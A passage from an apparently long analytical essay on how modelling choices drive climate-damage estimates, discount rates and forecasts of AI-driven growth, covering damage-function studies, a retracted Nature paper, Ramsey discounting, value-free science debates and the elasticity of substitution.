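They then tested every model on data that had not been used to fit it. In the first test, they fitted each model to about 20 years of data, used it to predict growth over the next five years, then moved the window forward and repeated the process. In the second, they predicted growth in the five years before each window instead. In the third, they divided the observations at random into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. After each test, they used a statistical procedure to remove models that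 had done significantly worse than the rest, until they could no longer distinguish between those that remained. This left 60 models in the forward test, 53 in the backward test and 32 in the random test.

In the forward test, 63 per cent of the models predicted worse than guessing average growth every time. Separate trends for each country were the main reason, because they fit past data too closely, as the flexible curve did with the noisy wave. Among models without such trends, the typical error changed by less than 1 per cent whichever temperature curve Newell and colleagues used, and models that left temperature out predicted no worse.

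A test of this kind could easily miss real damage from heat. Yearly growth in these countries has a standard deviation of about six percentage points, because of wars, commodity prices and much else. If a year half a degree hotter than usual cut growth by half a point, knowing this would reduce a forecaster's typical error by less than half of one per cent. Yet the same effect, if permanent, would leave an economy that stayed one degree warmer for 75 years at about half the size it would otherwise have reached.

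The surviving models differ widely in their estimates for 2100. Allowing for uncertainty about both the equation and its parameters, Newell and colleagues found a 95 per cent range from an 84 per cent loss to a 359 per cent gain for the best growth models under very high emissions. The range for the best level models was from an 8.5 per cent loss to a 1.8 per cent gain, and most of their central estimates were losses of 1 to 3 per cent.

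Burke and colleagues' model failed all three tests. Its estimate also changed sharply with small changes to the analysis. Newell and colleagues had to drop about 4 per cent of the observations to include earlier years' weather, and on this smaller sample the same equation gave a loss of 49 per cent instead of 23. On the full sample, removing the separate country trends turned the loss into a 12 per cent gain. The estimate is so sensitive because the United States, Japan and China, which together produced over 40 per cent of world output in 2010, all have average temperatures of about 14°C. Warming harms all three from the start if the ideal temperature is 13°C, but two degrees of warming help them if it is 15.4°C, as in another of the 800 models.

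Burke and colleagues may have included country trends to avoid mistaking a country's slow decline for the effect of its slow warming. A model can forecast growth badly and still estimate the effect of heat correctly. That is a reasonable defence of the trends, but it doesn't explain why so small a change in the data should double the loss.

Newell and colleagues think the evidence favours level effects. In growth models that included earlier years' weather, the rebound after a hot year was about as large as the harm, and level models made up most of the surviving sets. But they couldn't reject growth models at the usual 95 per cent standard. Their forward and backward tests also reached only five years, and the predictions of the two kinds of model diverge much later.

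### The same inputs for every study

Published estimates differ partly because studies start from different base years, use different climate projections and assume different population growth, as well as using different damage functions. Kopits and colleagues removed these differences in inputs by putting eight studies' damage estimates for the United States into one integrated assessment model. In their original form, seven of the studies implied losses in 2100 of between 1.6 and 13.8 per cent of American GDP, and Burke and colleagues' model implied 36.3 per cent. With common inputs, the seven implied losses of 0.4 to 3.4 per cent, and Burke and colleagues' model implied 16.5 per cent.

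Part of this fall is due to milder warming, since the original figures assumed very high emissions and the common inputs allow for a range of paths. The ranking is more informative than the fall. Several recent studies take a position between level and growth effects, in which a hot year lowers output for some years before the economy gradually catches up. Two of them, by Harding and colleagues and by Nath, Ramey and Klenow, appear below with the two extremes.

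| Source of the damage estimate | Effect of heat on US growth | Loss of US GDP in 2100 | Cost to the US of a ton of CO2 emitted in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke and colleagues | Permanent | 16.5% | $1,000 |
| Nath and colleagues | Lasts some years | 3.4% | $65 |
| Harding and colleagues | Lasts some years | 1.8% | $38 |
| Newell and colleagues (level version of Burke) | Temporary | 0.5% | $10 |

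The top and bottom rows use the same curve, the same kinds of control and almost the same data. The main difference is that one treats the damage as a growth effect and the other as a level effect. That choice multiplies the loss in 2100 by about 33 and the cost of a ton by 100.

Most of the newer studies reject permanent effects, partly because of the data and partly because of growth theory. Harding and colleagues argue that a country knocked below its normal path tends to catch up, and that a model without a term for catching up makes any growth effect permanent by construction. Nath and colleagues argue that new technology spreads between countries, so one country's growth rate can't stay below the others' forever. Both arguments are plausible, but they come from the family of models whose exact assumptions Growiec examined, so researchers are using one modelling choice to help settle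 another. The catch-up argument also concerns one country falling behind the rest, so it is less reassuring if heat slows innovation everywhere at once.

The estimate also depends on what counts as damage. All of these figures cover only GDP, which leaves out the value of a life. When Kopits and colleagues added deaths from heat and wildfire smoke to the seven studies without permanent effects, their range for the cost of a ton rose from $10–65 to $46–99.

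### A retracted estimate

Another widely used estimate failed for a more ordinary reason. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024) studied more than 1,600 regions over 40 years and concluded in *The economic commitment of climate change*, published in *Nature*, that the world was already committed to losing 19 per cent of its income within 26 years, whatever happened to emissions. According to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, a network of central banks and financial supervisors used the paper to update its climate scenarios.

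In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques. In *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*, Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025) objected to the economic data for Uzbekistan. Solomon Hsiang was one of Burke's two co-authors in 2015, so he was unlikely to play down climate damage. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that the original paper projected a 62 per cent loss by 2100, about three times earlier estimates of the same kind, and that its results were similar to those estimates without the Uzbek data. In *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, Schötz (2025) argued that the economies of neighbouring regions tend to grow and shrink together, so 1,600 regions supply much less independent evidence than their number suggests. The results were no longer statistically significant once he accounted for this.

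Kotz and colleagues accepted most of the criticism and retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), a statement from PIK, their institute in Potsdam, says that *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction and that the three will submit a new version for peer review. Their revised estimate is a 17 per cent loss instead of 19, with a wider margin of error. Since they changed both the data and the method, the small difference doesn't show how much the Uzbek figures alone mattered. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignores strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone.

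Anyone with the data could have found the Uzbek problem by leaving out one country at a time, because the result changes sharply without Uzbekistan. Someone ran this check in 2025. Critics have no comparably quick way to check whether a small growth effect will last until 2100.

### Averaging the studies

The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress on budgets and the economy, dealt with the disagreement by combining 15 studies. Shirley and Swanson (2025), in *The Effects of Climate Change on GDP in the 21st Century*, put the average loss of American GDP in 2100 at about 4 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of losing 21 per cent or more and a 5 per cent chance of gaining 6 per cent or more.

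Averaging studies requires choosing weights, and Shirley and Swanson openly describe theirs as subjective. They scored each study on whether it focused on the United States, on its method, and on how long it assumed the damage would last. On duration, they gave persistent but fading effects 0.7, permanent growth effects 0.2 and level effects 0.1, so they settled the dispute between level and growth effects mostly by favouring the position in between. The average loss is 3.3 per cent with equal weights for every study, 2.8 per cent if only the studies of the United States count, and 5.1 per cent if only those with persistent effects do.

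These averages are fairly close together, but the chance of a very bad outcome depends on another choice. Shirley and Swanson had to choose a shape for the probability curve around each study's estimate, and shapes with fatter tails make extreme results more likely. The loss that has a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded is 19 per cent with the thinnest tails they tried and about 34 per cent with the fattest. The shape they preferred gives 21 per cent.

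Their paper came out in February 2025, so its 15 studies include the one by Kotz and colleagues, which has a weight of 8 per cent. Leaving that study out lowers the average loss from 3.9 to 3.0 per cent and the 5 per cent figure from 21 to 17. Averaging spreads the risk of error, as Kuhn recommended, but one extreme study with a small weight can still account for nearly a quarter of the result.

### Weather in other countries

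All the estimates so far assume that a country's economy responds only to its own weather. Neal, Newell and Pitman (2025), in *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming*, added global average weather to three earlier models. They reason that a country with a failed harvest can usually import food from somewhere that had a good year, but that this works less well when many countries have a bad year together.

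Neal and colleagues compared a path of very high emissions with one of low emissions. Averaged across the models, the loss of world output in 2100 rose from about 11 per cent to about 40. It rose from 28 to 86 per cent in the version built on Burke and colleagues' equation, and from 11 to 40 in the version built on Kotz's, which Neal and colleagues fitted to their own national data. In a model by Kahn and colleagues, which assumes that economies adapt to a new climate within decades, it rose only from 4 to 19 per cent. Neal and colleagues then put a damage function that matched the larger losses into DICE, William Nordhaus's integrated assessment model. The level of warming that maximises welfare in DICE fell from 2.7°C, roughly the result of continuing current policies, to 1.7°C, which would meet the targets of the Paris Agreement.

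The mechanism is believable, and it is odd to leave world trade out of a model of the world economy, but the size of the effect is much less certain. World temperature has only one value a year, so there are about 60 observations of it however many countries are in the data. Economists normally deal with worldwide shocks, such as an oil crisis, by giving each year its own term in the equation. Those terms would also absorb the effect of world temperature, so Neal and colleagues leave them out. Their result did hold when they controlled for El Niño and for carbon dioxide levels. Kopits and colleagues left a different study of global temperature out of their comparison because its method makes it harder to control for other things that change over time.

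### Pindyck's charge and the replies

In *Climate Change Policy*, the economist Robert Pindyck (2013) asked what integrated assessment models can tell us and answered "Very little". He called their treatment of climate damage "completely ad hoc, with no theoretical or empirical foundation", and argued that modellers can choose functional forms and parameters so freely that they can get almost any result they want. As an example, he compared Nordhaus's estimate of the social cost of carbon, around $20 or less, with Nicholas Stern's, which was above $200. Nordhaus would have reached roughly Stern's figure with Stern's inputs, which include the discount rate as well as the damage function, and vice versa.

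Modellers often respond to uncertainty by attaching a probability distribution to each parameter and running the model thousands of times with random draws. Pindyck (2017), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, replied that this would "buy us nothing". In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), he explains that economists don't know the right distributions, or even the right equations.

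Newell and colleagues later published results that support him on the equations. Among the surviving growth models with a curved response to temperature, the projected change in GDP had a standard deviation of 83 per cent of GDP from the choice of equation alone, and 122 per cent from uncertainty about the parameters within each equation. Thousands of random draws within one equation would not have captured the variation due to the choice of equation.

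Weyant (2017) defended the models in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*. Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, summarize his argument that the uncertainty comes more from gaps in scientific and economic knowledge than from flaws in the models, and that modellers should report it better. They add that governments need a number to weigh regulations, and that leaving out the cost of carbon in effect sets it at zero, which is wrong. They would keep the models and update the estimates as knowledge improves.

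Pindyck proposed asking a panel of experts instead. But the experts would also have to decide whether heat permanently slows growth, and they might not state their assumption. In a published model, an outsider can find the assumption and replace it, as Newell and colleagues did. Metcalf and Stock's argument has a gap too, because needing a number doesn't make any particular number reliable. Both $10 and $1,000 are above zero, but they would justify very different policies.

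Since Pindyck's remark about empirical foundations in 2013, economists have put a great deal of data behind damage functions. The data make permanent growth effects as large as those Burke and colleagues estimated look unlikely, but they haven't settled the shape of the curve or ruled out a small lasting effect on growth. They also don't help estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which worried Pindyck most, because they cover ordinary hot and cool years and not events such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Both Newell and colleagues and Kopits and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave such events out.

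## Can value judgements be kept out of a model?

The social cost of carbon depends on how long the damage from a hot year lasts, which more data may eventually show. Through the discount rate, it also depends on how much people alive today ought to care about people alive a century from now, and no data will settle that question.

### Two moral numbers in one formula

Economists usually build the discount rate from a formula that the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

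discount rate = δ + η × g

Here g is a forecast of how fast consumption per head will grow. The other two symbols are harder to call facts. The rate of pure time preference, δ, discounts people's welfare merely because they live later. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much.

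The formula comes from a model in which society adds up everybody's welfare over time. Compared with a dollar today, a dollar that arrives t years from now counts for

e^(−δt) × (C(t) / C(0))^(−η)

where C is consumption per head. The part with δ is the markdown for lateness and the part with η is the markdown for wealth. If consumption grows steadily at the rate g, then C(t)/C(0) is e^(gt), and the whole expression becomes e^(−(δ + ηg)t), which is ordinary discounting at Ramsey's rate.

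Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a δ of 0.1 per cent and an η of 1. DICE-2007, a version of Nordhaus's model, used 1.5 per cent and 2. The table applies both pairs, and the two mixed cases, to $1,000 of climate damage 100 years from now, assuming growth of 1.3 per cent a year.

| δ and η | Discount rate | What $1,000 of damage in 100 years counts for today |
|---|---|---|
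| 0.1% and 1 (Stern) | 1.4% | $249 |
| 0.1% and 2 | 2.7% | $70 |
| 1.5% and 1 | 2.8% | $63 |
| 1.5% and 2 (Nordhaus) | 4.1% | $18 |

Changing either δ or η alone reduces Stern's figure by about three-quarters. With Stern's δ, the welfare of someone living in 100 years counts for about 90 per cent as much as that of someone alive now, and with Nordhaus's it counts for 23 per cent. The effect of η is less intuitive. A century of growth at 1.3 per cent makes people 3.6 times as rich, so a high η, which many people would choose because they dislike inequality, makes damage to those richer descendants matter less.

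### Can the market supply the rate?

Nordhaus defended the higher rate by pointing to markets. In Ramsey's model, an economy that saves the right amount has a return on safe capital equal to δ + ηg, so an economist can skip the moral argument and look up the return. There is a good practical reason to do this. If ordinary investments earn 4 per cent and a climate project earns 1.4, future generations would be richer if people today made the ordinary investments and left them the proceeds. (Somebody does have to leave them the proceeds.)

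But markets offer many returns. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) report in *Discounting Disentangled* that government bonds around the world earned about 1.8 per cent a year after inflation between 1900 and 2016, and short-term government bills about 0.8 per cent. Since 2000 bonds have earned 4.8 per cent and bills −0.5 per cent. The $1,000 of damage counts for $9 at 4.8 per cent, $451 at 0.8 per cent, and more than $1,600 at −0.5 per cent. Even an economist who only wants to report the safe return therefore has a wider range to choose from than the gap between Stern and Nordhaus. Shares earn more than bonds because their owners bear more risk, and the return on shares is relevant if cutting emissions is more like owning shares than like buying insurance.

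Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's very low rate but thought economists were much less sure than they supposed about which interest rate suits climate change. Stern (2013), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, replied to critics that standard discounting often overlooks problems with market information and pays too little attention to how large the damage could be. Large damage could change the discount rate by reducing growth, g, which is part of the formula. If warming permanently took one percentage point off growth, g would be 0.3 per cent, and the $1,000 would count for $671 with Stern's numbers and $125 with Nordhaus's.

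Even a perfect market rate would reflect only the preferences of people who trade now, not those of future generations. Letting today's savers decide is itself a judgement about whose preferences matter.

The alternative is to derive the rate from ethics. Ramsey and the economists Pigou and Harrod thought each generation's welfare should count equally, which makes δ zero, and Stern's 0.1 per cent is close to zero. But ethical arguments don't lead to a single number either. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, objected that Stern had ignored agent-relative ethics, a tradition going back to David Hume in which people may properly care more about those close to them. They thought this view probably matched public attitudes around the world, and it would justify discounting.

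### What discounting experts recommend

In 2014, Drupp and colleagues surveyed experts to find out how far they disagree about discounting. They invited 627 scholars who had published on the subject in leading economics journals, and 185 gave figures. They asked each expert for a recommended long-term discount rate for safe public projects, the lowest and highest rates they could accept, and separate values for δ, η, growth and the safe interest rate.

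The median recommendation was 2 per cent, and 77 per cent of the experts could accept that rate. Individual recommendations ranged from 0 to 10 per cent. Stern's 1.4 per cent was acceptable to 58 per cent of the experts, and 31 per cent could accept 4.5 per cent, the long-term rate that Drupp and colleagues attribute to Nordhaus. Most thought both ethics and market forecasts should count, and the average weight on ethics was 62 per cent. Experts who gave ethics all the weight typically recommended a rate about two percentage points lower than those who gave it none.

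The experts agree more than the quarrel between Stern and Nordhaus would suggest, and 92 per cent could accept some discount rate between 1 and 3 per cent. Even so, the present value of the same damage is $370 at 1 per cent and $52 at 3 per cent. The experts agree less about the components of the rate. For δ, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 per cent and the highest was 8. Only 36 experts recommended the rate that Ramsey's formula gives for their own δ, η and g. On average the formula gave 3.5 per cent and the experts recommended 2.3, and many explained in comments that they had allowed for uncertain growth or for nature becoming scarcer. So the experts can accept similar rates for different reasons. The survey can't show whether they are right about the ethics, on which economists have no special authority.

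### How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

The value of η also decides how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for rapid growth from AI, a question unrelated to discounting. Charles Jones, who objected to Lucas's exponent of 1, asks this question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his first model, AI makes consumption per head grow by 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies. Jones describes the risk figures as "completely made up".

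An American's year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, or roughly six times average yearly consumption. Another year of AI therefore costs 1 per cent of that, or 6 per cent of consumption, and brings a gain of 10 per cent, so it is worth having. But as people get richer, they value life more highly relative to consumption, and once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, the gain no longer exceeds the cost. How soon they reach that point depends on η, which Jones writes as γ.

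| η | Years of using the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With η at 1, extra consumption always adds a fair amount to welfare, so a very long run of growth is worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. With η at 2 or more, welfare cannot rise above a fixed limit, however much consumption grows. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the best policy at all three values of η is never to start.

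In a second model, Jones treats the risk as a single gamble at the outset and calculates the largest risk worth taking. With growth of 10 per cent, it is 35 per cent when η is close to 1, 4.9 per cent when η is 2 and 1.9 per cent when η is 3. When η is 1 or less and AI promises unlimited consumption, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values above 1. Lucas chose an exponent because it produced steady growth, and Jones leans towards a parameter value partly because the alternative leads to a conclusion he dislikes. That is understandable, but his moral judgement is then guiding the model, so the model can't also serve as independent support for that judgement.

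The median answer for η in the discounting survey was 1, a value that justifies the one-in-three gamble in Jones's first model, though presumably few of those experts would endorse that gamble. Drupp and colleagues point out that η can stand for dislike of inequality between generations or for dislike of risk, and their respondents probably had inequality in mind. The standard formula uses one number for both, even though a person can hold different views on the two.

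### Must a scientist weigh the cost of a mistake?

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether scientists should make value judgements. Under the value-free ideal, moral and political values should play no part in justifying a scientific finding. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) bases it on the democratic principle that legitimate institutions, not a handful of experts, should set a society's goals. Sikorski, who also defends the ideal, writes that philosophers generally regarded it as obsolete for about thirty years, but that some have recently looked at it more favourably.

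Richard Rudner made the classic objection in 1953. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much stronger evidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

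Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 with the case of dioxins, industrial pollutants that may cause cancer. If scientists wrongly conclude that dioxins are dangerous, regulators may shut down useful businesses, and if they wrongly conclude the opposite, people may fall ill. Researchers weigh these two errors well before they reach a conclusion, when they interpret ambiguous data, set a level of statistical significance, and choose between a model with a safe threshold and one in which risk rises in a straight line from the smallest dose. The last of these is a choice of functional form, like the choice among the town's three curves.

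The argument fits an economist who reads the discount rate off markets, because that economist is making a forecast that may be wrong. A rate that is too high will lead governments to neglect distant damage, and one that is too low will lead them to spend money on cutting emissions when it would have done more good elsewhere. How far to trust fifteen years of bond yields depends partly on which mistake seems worse. The argument fits δ less well, because no later measurement could reveal that an economist had the wrong δ. The value judgement enters the formula directly, rather than through a decision about how to handle uncertainty.

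The argument also applies to the choice of features. Jones's second model can include or omit the possibility that AI lengthens lives. If AI halves the death rate, the largest acceptable risk of extinction with η at 2 rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent, because longer lives, unlike extra consumption, are the same kind of benefit as avoiding extinction. Nobody knows yet whether AI will do this, so a modeller risks persuading a government to forgo cures by leaving the feature out, or to take a reckless gamble by including it.

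### Reporting the answer for each set of values

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can state how probable each one is and let whoever acts on it weigh the consequences. This works for a forecast of bond yields but badly for δ, since it is unclear what evidence could give a δ of 0.1 per cent a probability of 30 per cent. Drupp and colleagues cite work by Freeman and Groom showing that the right way to combine experts' rates depends on whether the experts are uncertain about forecasts or disagree about values. Averaging Stern's and Nordhaus's rates gives 2.75 per cent, which values the $1,000 of damage at $66, while averaging their two dollar figures gives $133, about twice as much.

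Betz's version of the reply avoids this difficulty because it doesn't rely on probabilities alone. Scientists can give a range, show the results of several models, or make the finding conditional on an assumption. He cites the guidance for authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. As he reads it, authors who can't agree on a probability should give a range, and those who can't agree on a range should give an order of magnitude.

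The discount rate is the best-known value judgement in climate economics and one of the easiest to separate from the rest of the model, because its effect can be stated conditionally. If δ is 0.1 per cent and η is 1, the damage counts for $249. If δ is 1.5 per cent and η is 2, it counts for $18. Someone who rejects both pairs of numbers can still accept these statements. Betz notes that Douglas also recommends conditional findings of this sort, so the two sides are closer on this point than the titles of their papers suggest.

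Douglas also objects that anyone who states an uncertainty has decided that the remaining doubt is too small to matter, which she regards as another moral judgement. Betz answers that scientists can weaken a claim until no reasonable person would doubt it, and he compares any further doubt to doubting that the external world exists. He seems right about the conditional statement, which is only arithmetic. But weakening a claim can make it useless. A range wide enough to cover every expert in the survey would run from 0 to 10 per cent, and $1,000 of damage would be valued at anywhere from 7 cents to $1,000. An adviser who reports 1 to 3 per cent instead has decided that the views outside that range can be left out.

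The philosopher Stephen John argues in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* that the IPCC has to "translate" its claims. Betz also mentions the worry that policymakers may ignore very careful advice, but he says those who raise it offer no detailed evidence.

Features are harder to handle with conditional statements. Jones reports his results both with and without longer lives. But he also names features that neither version includes, such as spending on AI safety or waiting until the risk falls, and his tables don't show how much those would matter. Ten optional features make 1,024 versions of a model, so someone has to choose which to show.

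A modeller also cannot always report the effect of a value judgement separately. Jones reran his second model with a lower discount rate, which gives future generations more weight, for the case where AI brings unlimited consumption and η is 2. Without longer lives, the largest acceptable gamble fell from 7 to 3 per cent, because there was more future to lose. With longer lives, it rose from 30 to 91 per cent, because many more generations would enjoy them. The effect of giving future generations more weight therefore depends on whether the model includes longer lives.

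### Values in the code

Eric Winsberg, a philosopher who studies computer simulation, thinks the reply to Rudner fails for large climate models even when scientists report only probabilities. Teams build these models over decades, each adding to earlier teams' code. Early teams decide which processes to represent first and which outputs most need to be accurate, perhaps global temperature before regional rainfall. Those priorities partly reflect what people cared about at the time, and they affect the probabilities scientists later draw from the model. Nobody could list all of these priorities, so nobody can make the finding conditional on each one.

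Wendy Parker, another philosopher of science, thinks Winsberg exaggerates the influence of social values, because modellers make many of these choices for practical reasons, such as what their computers can run. She still finds the older argument from the consequences of error well suited to climate prediction. Her point about practical reasons is fair, but an omission made for convenience can have consequences that people care about, as it did when development economists left out economies of scale.

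Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* gives a milder example of how a model's purpose shapes it. Ecologists have built two models of why natural beech forests in central Europe are patchy. The earlier one divides the ground into squares and doesn't represent height. The later one stacks four layers on each square, from seedlings to the upper canopy, so it can show how a storm that topples the tallest trees affects the forest for about a century. Weisberg doesn't count the missing height as an error in the earlier model, which was never meant to represent it. Practising modellers, as he describes them, think the choice of a model depends on scientists' interests, even if the model's relation to the forest is objective.

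A defender of the value-free ideal can accept that values may reasonably decide which question to ask. The difficulty comes when someone uses the model to answer a different question. A government that priced a ton of carbon dioxide from damage estimates covering only GDP would be assigning no cost to deaths from heat, even if none of the economists involved believed that was right.

Winsberg's problem is more serious in larger models. In DICE, δ and η are two visible inputs, and Jones's model consists of a few equations to which a competent student could quickly add a feature. An outsider who wants to know why a climate simulation represents clouds as it does may have to find a programmer who has since retired.

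## How much can one choice change a forecast of AI and growth?

When Jones weighed growth from AI against the risk of extinction, he assumed that AI would make consumption grow by 10 per cent a year. Economists' estimates of this figure differ by a factor of more than 100. They disagree mostly about the values of a few numbers and about what to leave out, which today's data can't settle. In some models, one of these numbers, the elasticity of substitution, determines whether growth fades away or becomes infinite.

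### Published forecasts on one scale

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts by two leading economists. Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71 per cent over ten years, or about 0.07 per cent a year. Anton Korinek's scenarios reach growth of 18 per cent a year, of which AI adds about 16 points, since the economy would grow by about 2 per cent anyway. The yearly gap is therefore more than 200-fold. The article puts it at 25-fold because it compares Acemoglu's ten-year figure with Korinek's yearly one.

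Part of the gap arises because Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Higher productivity also attracts investment, so the effect on GDP would be larger, perhaps 0.12 percentage points a year, but the gap would still be well over 100-fold.

Other forecasts fall in between. AI Frontiers reports forecasts of about 0.5 percentage points a year from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and 1.5 from the bank Goldman Sachs. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites 0.7 from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out three scenarios for 2030, with GDP growing by 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 per cent a year, against 2 per cent without AI.

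| Forecast | Points that AI adds to yearly growth | What is growing |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Productivity, average over ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.4 | GDP, in the year to January 2030 |
| OECD | 0.5 | Productivity, average over ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 | Productivity, average over ten years |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | Productivity, average over ten years |
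| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 3.4 | GDP, in the year to January 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 13.4 | GDP, in the year to January 2030 |
| Korinek's earlier scenarios | up to 16 | GDP, in the fastest scenario |

The main disagreement is about how much work AI will be able to do. According to AI Frontiers, Acemoglu divides work into easy tasks, where success is easy to measure, and hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers. He thinks AI will affect only about 5 per cent of output. Korinek thinks tasks vary continuously in difficulty and that AI will keep becoming able to do harder ones.

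Korinek and colleagues show how such views turn into a growth figure. To a first approximation,

productivity gain = labour's share of income × tasks AI can affect × share of those done with AI × saving on each

Labour's share is 60 per cent in all three scenarios, and the authors measure the saving in logarithms.

| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks AI can affect | Share of those done with AI | Saving on each | Productivity gain |
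|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 3.2% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 14.4% |

Each of the three inputs at most triples between the first row and the last, but their product rises twentyfold. Two economists could therefore disagree fairly mildly about each input and still produce forecasts as far apart as those in the first and last rows. The modest scenario reproduces Acemoglu's 0.7 per cent but reaches it sooner.

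The 2030 values are assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. In their model, AI adds to research budgets by making the economy richer, but new ideas don't make AI better. They acknowledge that the model therefore can't produce runaway growth and probably understates AI's effect on innovation. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of an AI company, but an interest in exciting forecasts is unlikely to explain an omission that makes the forecast less dramatic.

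### How easily can one task replace another?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, doesn't appear in that approximation. To see what it does, take an economy with two tasks, whose outputs are Y₁ and Y₂. Economists usually combine them with this formula:

Y = (½Y₁^ρ + ½Y₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose machines take over the first task and produce 100 units, and people still do the second and produce 1. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and output is 1/(½ × 0.01 + ½ × 1), or about 2. If σ is 2, ρ is ½, and output is (½ × 10 + ½ × 1)², or about 30. The formula divides by zero when σ is exactly 1, but as σ approaches 1, output approaches the square root of 100 × 1, which is 10. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of output from the first task, with the second always at 1.

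| Output of the first task | Total if σ = 0.5 | Total if σ = 1 | Total if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.048 | 1.049 | 1.049 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

In the first row, where the first task has grown by only 10 per cent, the three columns are so close that an economist would need extremely precise data to tell them apart. The last row is far outside anything in the record.

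When σ is below 1, the scarce task puts a ceiling on total output, however productive the machines become. Economists call such a task a weak link. The ceiling depends heavily on σ. In this example it is 1.35 when σ is 0.3, 2 when σ is 0.5, 3 when σ is 0.61 and 512 when σ is 0.9. Recent models of AI use σ values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.61, and Charles Jones is an author of both the paper that uses 0.3 and the one that uses 0.5.

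Korinek and colleagues take their σ of 0.5 from earlier work that traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Over a few years, the choice of σ matters mainly to people who already expect a great deal from AI. Changing σ from 0.5 to 2 in their formula, with every other input the same, raises the productivity gain by 2030 from 0.7 to 0.8 per cent in the modest scenario and from 13 to 22 per cent in the extreme one.

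### Weak links in the American economy

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and give two reasons. The first is that estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are almost always below 1. One review puts the average at 0.3, and two recent studies estimate 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5. In their model these figures are upper limits on σ, because firms also automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

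Their second reason is the share of income that goes to computers. When a task becomes abundant, its share of income falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1. In the example with outputs of 100 and 1, the abundant task earns 1 per cent of income if σ is 0.5 and 91 per cent if σ is 2. A computer chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent.

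This evidence on σ is better than most modellers of the distant future can offer. But it comes from machines that did a limited set of tasks extremely fast while people did the rest, so it can't show how the economy would respond to a machine that could learn whichever task was limiting output.

Jones and Tonetti also argue that automation has produced growth by moving more and more tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. Suppose a worker does a task for $10. The firm buys a machine once the machine can also do the task for $10, so it saves nothing at first. But if machines get 5 per cent cheaper every year, the task costs about $6 ten years later. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023.

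To get such figures they needed to know how many tasks businesses had automated in each period, and no statistical agency records this. They considered hiring a team of research assistants to search the literature. Instead they asked Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes reports, and they call this step "heroic". The answers enter the calculation like this:

yearly growth from everything except machines ≤ 2.3 − x/(1 − σ)

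The 2.3 per cent is the measured annual growth of labour productivity in American business since 1950, and x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. With σ at 0.3, they find that the right side is −0.1, which implies an x of about 1.7. If σ were 0.5, the same x would give −1.1. That would mean that workers' skill at any given task, together with every other source of growth apart from machines, had shrunk by at least 1 per cent a year for seventy years. This is hard to believe, so either 0.5 is too high or the chatbot's estimate of the pace of automation is.

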